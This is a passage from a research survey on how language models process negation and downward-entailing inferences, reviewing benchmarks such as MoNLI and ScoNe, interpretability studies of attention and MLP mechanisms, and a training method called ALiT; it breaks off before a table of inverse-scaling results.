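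But MoNLI can't show whether a model has learned the full rule or just "reverse if there is a 'not'", because none of its pairs has a second negation. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) expanded each of the 1,202 negated pairs into six versions, with up to two negations that might or might not apply to the changed noun. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", for example, the negation does not affect the inference from "racehorse" to "horse". The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, after three kinds of training.

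| Negations in the sentence | Direction | General NLI data | Plus MoNLI | Plus MoNLI and ScoNe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | upward | 82.0 | 96.2 | 100 |
| One, not applying to the noun | upward | 86.0 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Two, neither applying | upward | 81.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| One, applying | downward | 5.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two, one applying | downward | 5.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two, both applying | upward | 91.0 | 8.9 | 100 |

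After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa usually ignored negations that did not apply to the noun, so it was doing more than detecting the word "not". Its scores fit the rule "reverse if at least one negation applies", which gives the wrong answer only in the last row. After training on examples of all six kinds, it got everything right, including on nouns absent from that training. Each round of training taught the simplest rule that fitted the examples, and only data with double negation ruled out the wrong rule.

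### InstructGPT and the dog

Truong and colleagues suggested that InstructGPT scored low on MoNLI (47%, and 40% with a hint about negation) because its knowledge of hypernyms interfered. In their account, the model uses the fact that a dog is an animal to infer correctly that someone who owns a dog owns an animal, but then wrongly infers that someone who does not own a dog does not own an animal. As support, they cite an explanation by ChatGPT that contains this mistake. (Where they give this account, they state the first inference backwards, from animal to dog, but their introduction states it correctly.)

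The suggestion is plausible, but the scores support it only weakly. A model that always made this mistake would score close to zero, as BERT did. The 200 items appear to be MoNLI's test set of negated pairs, 88 of which involve dogs. Guessing on 200 balanced items would usually score between 43% and 57%, so a model that scored 47% could be guessing or mostly giving one answer. The 40% is better evidence, because guessing would rarely score that low. Separate scores for valid and invalid pairs would help settle this, since a model with the wrong rule should fail on both.

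She and colleagues tested the same version of InstructGPT, text-davinci-003, with several wordings of the question. On pairs where a single negation applied to the noun, it scored between 44% and 66% without solved examples. With solved examples and a request to reason step by step, it reached 69% on these pairs, but it scored at least 97% on the three kinds of sentence in which no negation applied.

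InstructGPT did much better when the same knowledge helped it to continue a story. In one story, Glen is not a fan of learning maths and then finds out that his new school requires a calculus course. In a sensible continuation, Glen will be unhappy about this because calculus is maths. Without solved examples, 90% of the model's continuations of such negated stories were coherent, among the cases on which the researchers agreed. They concluded that the model could reason about negation but struggled when the task looked unlike its training. This may overstate the model's ability, because the unhappy tone of "not a fan" could prompt a suitable continuation without any inference from maths to calculus.

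Text-davinci-003 dates from 2022, and nobody appears to have published MED, MoNLI or ScoNe scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The early failures help explain how a model can get these inferences wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often current models do.

### Looking for the reversal inside a model

Geiger, Richardson and Potts also asked whether BERT, once it could do the task, computed the relation between the nouns and then reversed it. They began with probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. The probes identified which noun was more general from almost every location the researchers examined. This shows that the information is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it.

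To test whether BERT uses the information in its vectors, the researchers swapped vectors between sentence pairs. Suppose one vector records that the step from "pugs" to "dogs" goes from specific to general. If BERT uses that information, its answer about pugs should flip when the vector is replaced with one from the step from "trees" to "elms", which goes from general to specific. A vector from another specific-to-general step should leave the answer unchanged.

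They tried this for every combination of MoNLI examples, about seven million swaps, at one location in BERT's third layer. They found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, in which every swap had the predicted effect. If swaps had affected the answers at random, even one group larger than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. But the largest group contains less than 4% of MoNLI's examples and covers only 13 of its 69 specific nouns, so the researchers claimed only that BERT "partially embeds" the rule.

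A later method found a much better match, but the result was harder to interpret. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, searched for combinations of neurons instead of swapping whole vectors. In a model trained to solve the task perfectly, they found a combination for which 100% of the swaps had the predicted effect. But they could split it into two parts, one identifying each noun. The combination that seemed to represent the fact that dogs are mammals only stored "dog" and "mammal" separately, so the model must have worked out the relation between them later. The experiment shows that swaps can work perfectly even when the model has not stored the concept the researchers had in mind.

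### What "any" and "ever" reveal

All these models had extra training on labelled inferences, so grammar is more useful as evidence about next-token prediction alone. "Any" and "ever" occur mostly in downward-entailing positions, and a model that recognised such positions would predict these words better.

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained small next-token models on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. The models were LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time. The test sentences came in pairs, one with a suitable context for a negative polarity item (NPI) such as "any" or "ever" and one without, as in "A lady rarely" and "A lady sometimes". The pairs covered nine kinds of context, including negation, quantifiers, conditionals, questions and "only".

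The models gave the polarity item a higher probability in the suitable context in 72% to 93% of pairs, depending on the kind of context. A probe reading the model's internal state just before the item distinguished the two contexts 97% of the time. The researchers then trained the probe on eight kinds of context and tested it on the ninth, to check whether the models had one general category or nine separate ones. Accuracy was above 90% for five kinds but only 66% for superlatives, such as "the oldest dish".

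The researchers then compared the direction the probe used with the one the model used to predict each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. When they ranked the words by how similar the two directions were, the median rank of 11 polarity items was 9. Evidently the model predicted these words from much the same information that the probe detected.

To test whether the models had simply memorised which words appear near "any", the researchers removed every sentence with a polarity item from the training text and trained new models. The probe still reached 95%, so the models had used other patterns in the text to learn to distinguish these contexts. The researchers also removed polarity items from only one kind of context at a time, to test whether a model that had never seen "any" or "ever" after a negation like "not", for example, would still expect them there. Accuracy fell from 82% to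 69% for negation and from 88% to 81% for adverbs like "rarely". Memorised combinations clearly helped, but the models also generalised from the other contexts.

This is good evidence that next-token prediction can teach a category that closely matches downward entailment. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains that, in people, how convincing someone finds a downward inference predicts how acceptable they find "any" in the same position. Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge that the same need not be true of a model, and ask whether their models learned the inferences that these contexts allow or some other property the contexts share.

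One reason for doubt is that the list of contexts includes questions. "Did the boy ever listen?" is grammatical, but a question is neither true nor false, so it does not entail anything in the ordinary sense. A category that includes questions is useful for predicting "ever", but it is not quite the category needed for reasoning.

Even a perfect category would supply only part of the inference. To get from "Ann does not own an animal" to "Ann does not own a dog", a model must also encode that dogs are animals, combine this with the direction of the inference and use the result in its answer. Predicting "any" after "Ann does not own" requires none of this. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) suggests that models can also encode word relations incompletely. It trained probes to identify the relation in phrases like "The word animal relates to dog". Swapping the two words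 changed the scores for hyponyms by 0.24 to 0.29, while those for unrelated words stayed stable. The models had partly encoded that the words were related without encoding which was more general, although such an artificial phrase may not prompt them to do so.

BERT's knowledge of polarity items did not carry over to downward inference. Jumelet and colleagues describe earlier work that found BERT had considerable knowledge of where these items can appear, yet it got nearly every downward inference in MoNLI wrong after training on SNLI. Before the extra training on downward pairs, BERT scored 44% on the 266 downward pairs in MED with a polarity item such as "any" or "ever" in the hypothesis. It did worse on downward pairs overall, scoring 22.8%.

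### How far "not" reaches

A negation's scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for signs of scope in the vectors of BERT and RoBERTa. They trained a classifier to predict from one word's vector whether "not" appeared elsewhere in the sentence. If the models track scope, the classifier should be more accurate for words inside the scope than for words outside it.

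The classifiers were right 72% to 77% of the time on a set of sentences, half of which contained "not". Among words at the same distance from "not", accuracy was about three percentage points higher for those within its scope. In a second experiment, classifiers had to tell whether a hidden word was of the "any" type or the "some" type. Accuracy was again higher within the scope of "not", by between 1.4 points for the smaller RoBERTa and 8.7 points for the larger one.

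As a control, the researchers repeated the first test with "house", "often", "big" and "wrote" in place of "not", again comparing words in the same clause with words outside it. For the larger RoBERTa, the advantages were 4.7, 5.5, 1.1 and 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 for "not". The vectors may therefore reflect which words share a clause and contain nothing special about negation, though the researchers warn that the figures are not strictly comparable.

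Information about clauses could still help a model work out that the "not" in "The woman who does not smoke owns a dog" does not apply to the dog. DeBERTa, a related model, scored well on negations that did not apply to the noun, which shows that it can use such information after suitable training. It had trouble combining two negations that did apply.

### "Only", and whether people agree

Even specialists disagree about some operators. "Ever" is acceptable in "Only Ann has ever owned a dog", which suggests that "only" creates a downward-entailing position. But "Only Ann owns an animal" does not strictly entail "Only Ann owns a dog", because Ann's only animal might be a cat. The linguist Kai von Fintel proposed in 1999 that "only" is downward-entailing in a weaker sense, in which the inference has to hold only when we assume what the conclusion presupposes, here that Ann owns a dog. A model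 can correctly learn that "ever" is acceptable after "only", but it would be wrong to treat the inference from "animal" to "dog" as strictly valid on that basis.

If people often disagreed about sentences with such operators, some of the models' errors might reflect unclear questions. An earlier study by Haram Choi seemed to show such disagreement. In ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 human labels for each item, it found more disagreement when the hypothesis contained a downward or non-monotone operator. But ChaosNLI took from SNLI and MultiNLI only the items on which exactly three of the original five annotators agreed.

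*Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026) repeated the comparison without that selection, on nearly 30,000 items from SNLI and MultiNLI. The measure of difference runs from −1 to 1, and Choi decided in advance that differences below 0.10 would be negligible. All seven comparisons showed slightly more agreement on items with these operators, and the largest difference was 0.059. Human disagreement is therefore unlikely to explain models' poor scores on downward inferences. However, the evidence is indirect, because Choi counted sentences that contained an operator whether or not the answer depended on the direction of inference.

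"Only" was also a problem in this study. Choi rated 200 sentences to check the program that labelled the operators, and marked "only" as downward four times and upward three times. About ten of the 25 disagreements with the program involved operators whose classification linguists still dispute. A test of downward inference should leave these operators out or score them separately.

### Neural networks find monotone quantifiers easier

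Neural networks do not seem to have general difficulty with downward-entailing meanings. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) review experiments in which networks learn invented words for quantifiers. The network receives one of these words and a description of a situation, and learns to predict whether the quantifier is true of the situation. In the original experiments, networks learned "at least 4", which is upward-entailing, and "at most 3", which is downward-entailing, faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which is neither.

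A 2025 study by Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld extended this to a wide range of quantifiers and measured how close each one came to being monotone. Quantifiers closer to monotone were easier to learn, both for LSTMs and for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik use the result to explain a pattern across human languages. Their book, *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), describes the proposal that simple words like "some", "every" and "few" are always monotone or combinations of monotone meanings. On this view, no known language has a single simple word for "an even number of".

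The experiments compare monotone quantifiers with non-monotone ones, so they don't show that downward quantifiers are as easy as upward ones. They also test whether a network can tell when a sentence is true, not whether it can tell what the sentence entails. In principle the first ability is enough for the second, because a network that could judge "At most three dogs barked" and "At most three dogs barked loudly" in every situation could check that the latter is true whenever the former is. But these networks learned from situations paired with truth values, while next-token pretraining provides only text.

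## Why do models that register "not" still answer wrongly?

A model can register "not" and still answer wrongly, because "not" may make the wrong answer less likely but still more likely than the right one. Two 2026 studies found that this often happens in fairly recent models. Both also examined the models' internal calculations to find out how "not" changes a prediction and why the change is often too small.

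### "Frog" and "dog"

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (*How Language Models Process Negation*, 2026) tested six base models with about 7 billion parameters each. They chose base models so that the results would reflect pretraining and not later tuning. The prompts came in pairs, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt had one designated right answer, here "frog" for the first and "dog" for the second. Each of the 162 questions appeared in four wordings, which made 648 pairs.

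A model was right on the positive prompt if it gave "frog" a higher probability than "dog", and right on the negated prompt if it did the reverse. The table gives these scores in per cent, along with directional sensitivity (here, how often "not" moved the odds towards "dog"). For the last column, the researchers switched off part of each model.

| Model | Positive prompts | Negated prompts | Directional sensitivity | Negated prompts, late attention off |
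|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The models aren't guessing on negated prompts, although their scores look like it. If Llama 3.1 had ignored "not", it would have preferred the same word both times and scored only 4.8% on the negated prompts. To score 50.5%, it must have reversed its preference correctly in at least 45.7% of pairs. For the six models, this minimum ranges from 41.5% to 51.1%. By contrast, GPT-3 reversed its preference correctly between "most" and "few" in only 2.5% of Michaelov and Bergen's pairs. But their test was harder to pass, because "nails" is a strange thing for squirrels to gather, while "dog" is a natural answer to the prompt in the negation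 test.

The high sensitivity is not an accident of the words chosen. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the answers with random pairs of words, 500 times for each model, the average shift was always smaller.

The accuracy scores are harder to interpret, because the negated prompt has far more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model gives "frog" a probability of 0.04 and "dog" 0.03, and divides the other 0.93 among hundreds of other animals that aren't amphibians. It would complete the sentence correctly 96% of the time, but the test would count it as wrong. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by averaging the models' scores for several right and several wrong answers, which raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 53% and 64%. But an average doesn't add up the probability of all the right answers, so it could still understate how often a model would complete the sentence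 correctly. The models made some real errors, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird", but the accuracy scores don't show how common these were.

### Suppressing "amphibian" or constructing "not an amphibian"

A modern language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), with one vector for each token at every layer. In each layer, attention heads carry information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and then MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform each vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer.

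Zhou and colleagues considered two ways in which such a model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". With suppression, the model would raise the scores of animals in general and then lower those of frogs and newts. With construction, it would first combine "not" and "amphibian" into a vector that means roughly "mammal or reptile", and then raise the scores of words that fit. Earlier research on language models found attention heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to, which favours suppression. Some neuroscience research suggests that people use construction.

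To find out which method models use, the researchers traced how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B process "not". By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the vector at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained "not". Attention heads in the early layers had evidently copied information about the negation to the word it applied to.

The researchers then blocked attention in a few layers at a time, so that the last token could receive information only from itself and from the uninformative marker at the start of the text. The last token already gave those two positions 64% to 80% of its attention, which limits the disruption. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they blocked attention around layer 14. A related test, which replaced the attention output with the output from the matching positive prompt, also pointed to the middle layers.

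The middle layers therefore carry information the model needs to answer correctly, but that would be true of either method. To identify this information, the researchers used the logit lens to convert the attention output into a score for every word in the vocabulary. These layers raised the score of "solid" when the prompt contained "not gas", "America" when it contained "not in Asia", and "inland" when it contained "not located near the ocean".

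These examples support construction, since lowering the score of "gas" would not single out "solid". Zhou and colleagues then used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check the whole set. In more than 80% of examples, it identified a word related to the negated phrase among the ten most strongly promoted words in at least one layer. It identified words related to the original concept among the most strongly suppressed in only a little over 30%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models use both methods but rely more on construction.

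The two percentages are a weak basis for ranking the methods. The checker looked at ten words in each of nine layers, so it had 90 chances to find a match. Its instructions included an example that accepted "remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". Counting the same words on the positive prompts would show how many matches arise by chance. Suppression may also be harder to see with this technique, because the lowest-scoring words in a large vocabulary are often meaningless fragments.

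The researchers also looked for individual features in the later MLPs that promoted the right answers. In a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, they found one that promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They examined 20 prompts by hand and found such features in eight.

Tariq, Cong and colleagues give evidence in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* that a model can apply negation as a general operation. They used invented words so the model could not rely on facts about the world. In Gemma 2 27B, they found a small set of features that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike, and changing these features could reverse the model's logical judgement. GPT-2 Small scored close to chance on similar tasks.

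However, GPT-2 Small has components that respond to negation. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and traced most of its handling of negation to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. A component that responds to "not" therefore doesn't prove that a model has a general rule for using it.

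### Late layers that favour the wrong answer

When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention around layer 17 of Llama, accuracy on negated prompts went up. They concluded that some attention heads in these layers raise the scores of words that often appear with words in the prompt, whether or not the prompt contains "not". For example, the heads raise the score of "frog" when the prompt contains "amphibian", even if the prompt is negated.

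They then blocked all attention at the last token from a chosen layer through the top layer. With the best starting layer for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. The best starting layer was always in the upper half of the model, ranging from layer 17 of 32 in Llama to layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Accuracy on positive prompts stayed close to its usual level, so the answers to those prompts depended little on the blocked attention.

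This is good evidence that late attention causes some of the errors, but the results don't support Zhou and colleagues' decision to attribute the models' poor accuracy to it. Blocking late attention removed between 18% and 38% of each model's errors on negated prompts, so most of the errors remained. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they reported accuracy. But they wanted to show that the shortcut exists, not to remove as many errors as possible, and they acknowledge that blocking a narrower range of layers might work better.

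*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict in models told not to mention something. Early layers suppressed the forbidden word, while a few attention heads in the middle layers promoted it. The word became more likely immediately after the instruction, and the effect grew when longer or related text followed. The heads promoting the word were not in the late layers, so the location of the conflict seems to depend on the model or the task.

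### How the errors develop during pretraining

Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on published copies of OLMo 2 from different points in its pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in pretraining, then rose again and levelled off. The model was sensitive to "not" from an early stage. The researchers suggest that the shortcut forms early in pretraining, and that the negated scores near 50% therefore reflect a bias towards the positive answer rather than random guessing.

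The early fall probably has the same cause as larger models' lower scores after "few". Once the model has learned to associate frogs with amphibians, it tends to prefer "frog" after both prompts unless the effect of "not" is strong enough to reverse that preference.

During the recovery, "not" must have begun to outweigh the association in more of the pairs. The model was still learning by next-token prediction, so that objective can evidently improve the handling of negation as well as create the shortcut. But the improvement stopped while the model was still getting nearly half the negated prompts wrong. With results from a single model of this size, we can't tell whether a larger model, or one trained on different text, would have kept improving.

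### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Zhou and colleagues mostly compared probabilities, while Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, examined the answers that models gave. They took questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" from six existing benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Two benchmarks cover facts, two cover reasoning over supplied documents, and two cover pictures. After removing questions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning, they had 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions and reserved about half for testing.

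Kim, Koo and Lim argue in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that testing negation separately from knowledge can't show whether a wrong answer comes from the "not" or from not knowing the fact. They therefore counted a negated question only if the model had answered the original correctly. If a model correctly answers "Madrid" to the original question and repeats it for the negated one, the error can't be due to not knowing the fact.

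The table gives average results in per cent. The last column shows how often a changed answer was at least the right kind of thing, such as a city.

| Model | Original question right | Same answer after negation | Changed answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
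| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 32.4 | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

Every model repeated its original answer in more than a third of cases. Each row covers a different set of questions, because the models could answer different questions and Llama and OLMo were tested on only the four benchmarks without pictures. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The rates also varied widely between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer 26% of the time on one of the picture benchmarks and 65% of the time on SynthWorlds, which tests reasoning.

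GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether two answers were the same. In a sample, its judgments matched the human majority 98% of the time, so scoring errors do not explain the high rates of repetition.

The six open models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident of them, although the strength of this pattern varied. Yoon and colleagues also found that each model gave certain answers to negated questions especially often. If a model often answers "Paris" when asked for something that is not a given country's capital, it will be right about Spain but wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model repeated its original answer more often when that was also one of its frequent answers to negated questions.

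### Did the models reason before answering?

A model that can write out its reasoning could note that Madrid is the capital of Spain and then choose another city. Yoon and colleagues do not say whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could do this. Their appendices reproduce the instructions for judging the answers, but not the prompt or reasoning settings used to generate those answers.

The developers' default settings allow reasoning. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 uses "adaptive thinking" unless the user turns it off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives "medium" as the default reasoning effort, on a scale from "none" to "max". If Yoon and colleagues kept these defaults, the models could have reasoned and still repeated their answers about half and two-fifths of the time, though Claude might not have reasoned much about such a short question. If the researchers turned reasoning off, the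 results apply only to immediate answers.

Neither model is among the most capable available. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes a low-cost model roughly equivalent to the "nano" versions of earlier GPT-5 models, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* now lists Sonnet 5 as a legacy model. The results are good evidence that commercial models can make this error, but they don't show how often the best models of late 2026 make it, especially when they reason before answering.

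### How "Madrid" becomes "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues studied the mechanism in four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using questions on which the model had successfully changed its answer. To trace the effect of "not", they replaced the information passing between particular words with the corresponding information from the original question. They found that "not" first affected words such as "the capital of" in the early layers, and these words passed the effect on in the middle layers. Little of the effect travelled directly from "not" to the last token of the prompt.

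By that point, "not" changed the last token's vector in much the same direction whatever the question was about. When the researchers subtracted this direction at the best layer, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The direction seems to represent something like "give a different answer", without specifying which one. The evidence is weaker for other models. Subtracting the direction at the layer chosen for Qwen3.5 raised the rate of return to the original answer from 1.1% to only 11.6%, and doing so at Llama's chosen layer made almost no difference.

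The negation then had three effects in the later layers of Gemma:

- Attention heads that retrieve the original answer paid less attention to "Spain".
- Other heads paid more attention to "the capital of", which kept the answer within the category of cities.
- Certain neurons in the MLPs raised the scores of particular cities, such as "Paris".

To test these components, the researchers restored five attention heads and 256 neurons together to the values they had without "not". This moved the model's preference 35% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2% for randomly chosen components. These components matter, but they account for only about a third of the effect.

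The neurons tended to promote the same cities whatever the original answer was. Yoon and colleagues therefore argue that the models lower the original answer's score and raise the scores of these cities, rather than using their knowledge of the original answer to determine what to exclude. This fails if the original answer's score is not lowered enough or if that answer is one of the cities usually promoted.

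When Gemma wrongly repeated its answer, these changes were present but weaker. In the successes, "not" cut the share of one head's attention going to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. In the failures, that share started at 38.1% and was still 17.2% with the negation. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons made Gemma give a different answer in about 41% of its failures. Removing the information that five attention heads took from words like "Spain" corrected only about 5% of them.

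The link with confidence is harder to explain. In all four models, the selected attention heads gave the original answer no more support in the failures, although they should have if confident answers persist because the model retrieves them more strongly. Confidence may affect the answer through other components, or the questions that produce confident answers may differ in some other way.

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, supports the general account. It reports that "not" first merges with information about the relation, such as "capital of", and later reduces the model's attention to the subject.

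### Where the two accounts differ

Both research teams found that "not" affects the prediction through other words in the prompt, and that models both suppress the original answer and promote alternatives. They disagree about why this often fails. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model handles negation correctly in its middle layers, but a separate shortcut then overrides the result. Yoon and colleagues blame the handling of negation itself, which can be too weak and favours certain answers regardless of what the question excludes.

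They also describe the alternatives differently. In Zhou's account, the model constructs an alternative that depends on the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In Yoon's, it gives an answer it already favours, such as "Paris". The difference may come from the questions. Something that is not a gas is probably a solid or a liquid, so the negated phrase helps to identify the answer. But "not the capital of Spain" rules out only Madrid and gives no reason to prefer any other city, so a favoured answer is a sensible choice. A model could use both methods, depending on the question.

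The explanations of failure are also compatible. Blocking late attention removed fewer than two-fifths of the errors in Zhou's models, so a weak response to "not" could explain many of the rest. Zhou's team also studied base models, while Yoon's studied instruction-tuned ones. Running both sets of interventions on the same model and questions would show how much each cause contributes to the errors.

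### Training a model to respond more strongly to "not"

If the response to "not" is too weak, amplifying it should help. Yoon and colleagues developed a training method that does this, called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. ALiT calculates a target for each token's score:

target = original + β × (negated − original)

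Here "original" and "negated" are the token's scores after the two versions of the question, and β is at least 1. If β is 1, the target is the score the model gives after the negated question. Larger values exaggerate the change that "not" causes. ALiT uses the smallest β that puts some other token's score as far above the original answer's as the original answer's score had been above the next highest.

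Suppose "Madrid" scores 12 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes these scores to 9 and 7. The model still answers "Madrid". With β = 3, the targets are 12 + 3 × (−3) = 3 for "Madrid" and 6 + 3 × 1 = 9 for "Paris", so "Paris" leads by 6 points, the same margin "Madrid" had on the original question. A more confident original answer has a larger lead, so it gets a larger correction.

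The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from one benchmark and penalized it for changing its answers to the original questions. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on new questions from that benchmark, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. Average performance on four tests of general ability fell from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with another question's answer as the target, changed about as many answers but taught the model to give the same few repeatedly. On the training benchmark, its most common answer in each category made up about 92% of its responses. Two methods that penalised the original answer changed even more answers, but on that benchmark about half the new answers were the wrong type.

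ALiT builds its targets by exaggerating the model's existing response to "not", so its success suggests that this response usually pointed in a useful direction. But the published results are inconsistent. When they are split by whether the original answer was a favourite, ALiT's change rates are 40% and 67%, which cannot average to the overall rates of 85% and 97%. The tests also used the same style of question as the training, so the model may have learned mainly to avoid the obvious answer when a question contains "not". They don't show whether it would handle a double negative or a negated sentence in a contract any better.

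### An odd question

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and almost any answer except "Madrid" would be correct. Someone who received this question might assume that "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022), Jang, Ye and Seo found that larger GPT-3 and OPT models did worse on instructions containing "not", and suspected that the models treated the word as a grammatical error. Modern chatbots may be even more likely to do this, since developers train them to work out what users want. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at this than earlier models.

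The checks on the benchmark don't resolve this objection, because the study did not collect people's answers to the questions, so we don't know how often a person would also say "Madrid". GPT-5.6 Luna screened every question, with instructions not to reject one just for being unusual in conversation, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 by the same criteria. These checks show that the questions were mostly grammatical and clear.

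The link with confidence fits this objection as well as it fits a weak response to "not", because the better known the answer is, the more tempting it is to treat the question as a slip. The effect of favourite answers is somewhat harder to explain as a response to apparent slips, since people would have no special reason to suspect a mistake when the answer is the model's favourite. However, the model may also tend to be unusually confident about favourites like "Paris".

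Questions with many right answers create another problem, because the open models always gave their most likely answer. A model that gives "Madrid" a probability of 0.2 and splits the other 0.8 among correct cities, each below 0.2, will still answer "Madrid". This resembles the difficulty with "frog" and "dog". Asking "Which of these is not the capital of Spain, Madrid or Paris?" would avoid both problems, because the question is natural and has only one right answer.

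The oddness of the question cannot explain everything, though. Base models often gave "frog" a higher probability than "dog" after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". That is an unusual way to begin a sentence, but the "not" is hard to read as a slip, and base models are not trained to guess what a user meant.

### What this means for pretraining

Zhou's results count against the strongest version of the claim that pretraining fails to teach negation. The six models had learned from pretraining alone to shift their predictions the right way in at least 95% of pairs and often by enough to reverse a preference. The internal evidence from Llama and Mistral suggests that these two models could combine "not" with a concept to reach a suitable alternative, as well as lower the score of whatever followed "not".

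Truong and colleagues' claim that current objectives do not "properly" capture negation still holds in a weaker form, since a model that registers "not" but often answers from a stronger association does not capture negation properly. Yet neither study compared different pretraining objectives, so neither can show that next-token prediction causes the errors. The training text may instead contain too few sentences in which ignoring "not" leads to a bad prediction, or the models may be too small. Among the Gemma 3 models, the rate of repeated answers fell from 61% to 37% as size increased from 4 to 27 billion parameters, although these models were also instruction-tuned.

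Yoon's results are weaker evidence about pretraining, because all eight models had further training. They do show that instruction tuning doesn't always fix the problem, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct repeated its answer 71% of the time.

Both studies test whether a model can avoid an excluded answer, which is easier than working out what a negated sentence entails. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model only has to name an animal outside one category, whereas MoNLI requires it to reverse an inference between two categories. Zhou and colleagues also limited their study to explicit negation with words like "not" and "cannot", so the mechanisms they found may not extend to "nobody", "seldom" or "few".

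## What improves the handling of negation: scale, data or a new objective?

If next-token prediction causes models' trouble with negation, a model trained on the same text with a different objective should do better. No one appears to have run that comparison on a large model. Researchers have changed a model's size, its later training, its text or its objective, but they often changed two of these at once, so most improvements have more than one possible cause.

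### The beagle question

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 submissions. One winner, NeQA, consists of multiple-choice questions with "not" added after "is", which reverses the right answer. For example, "A beagle is not a type of" has the options "dog" and "pigeon". The questions are odd but clear enough that contract workers who answered a sample agreed with the intended answers 98% of the time.

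Small models answered roughly at random. Once training passed about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly what the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed, many model families fell below chance, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all of Anthropic's models. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the fall to a distractor task, an easier task that a model can do in place of the intended one. Here the distractor is to answer as if "not" were absent. Small models can do neither task, while larger ones can do only the easier one and so pick "dog". Still larger models might manage the intended task, which would make the curve U-shaped.

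Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, put this explanation into a formula:

accuracy on negated questions = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s)

Here q is the model's accuracy on the original questions, and s is the probability that adding "not" makes it switch to the other option. If the model always ignores "not", s is 0 and its accuracy on the negated questions is 1 − q, so its score on them falls as it learns more facts. If it always switches, s is 1 and its accuracy on them is q.

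They tested several families of models on 100 of the 1,718 questions in an enlarged version of NeQA. The table gives the results for OpenAI's models in per cent. For the last two columns, the prompt also included solved examples, with answers only in the first of these columns and with the reasoning written out in the second.

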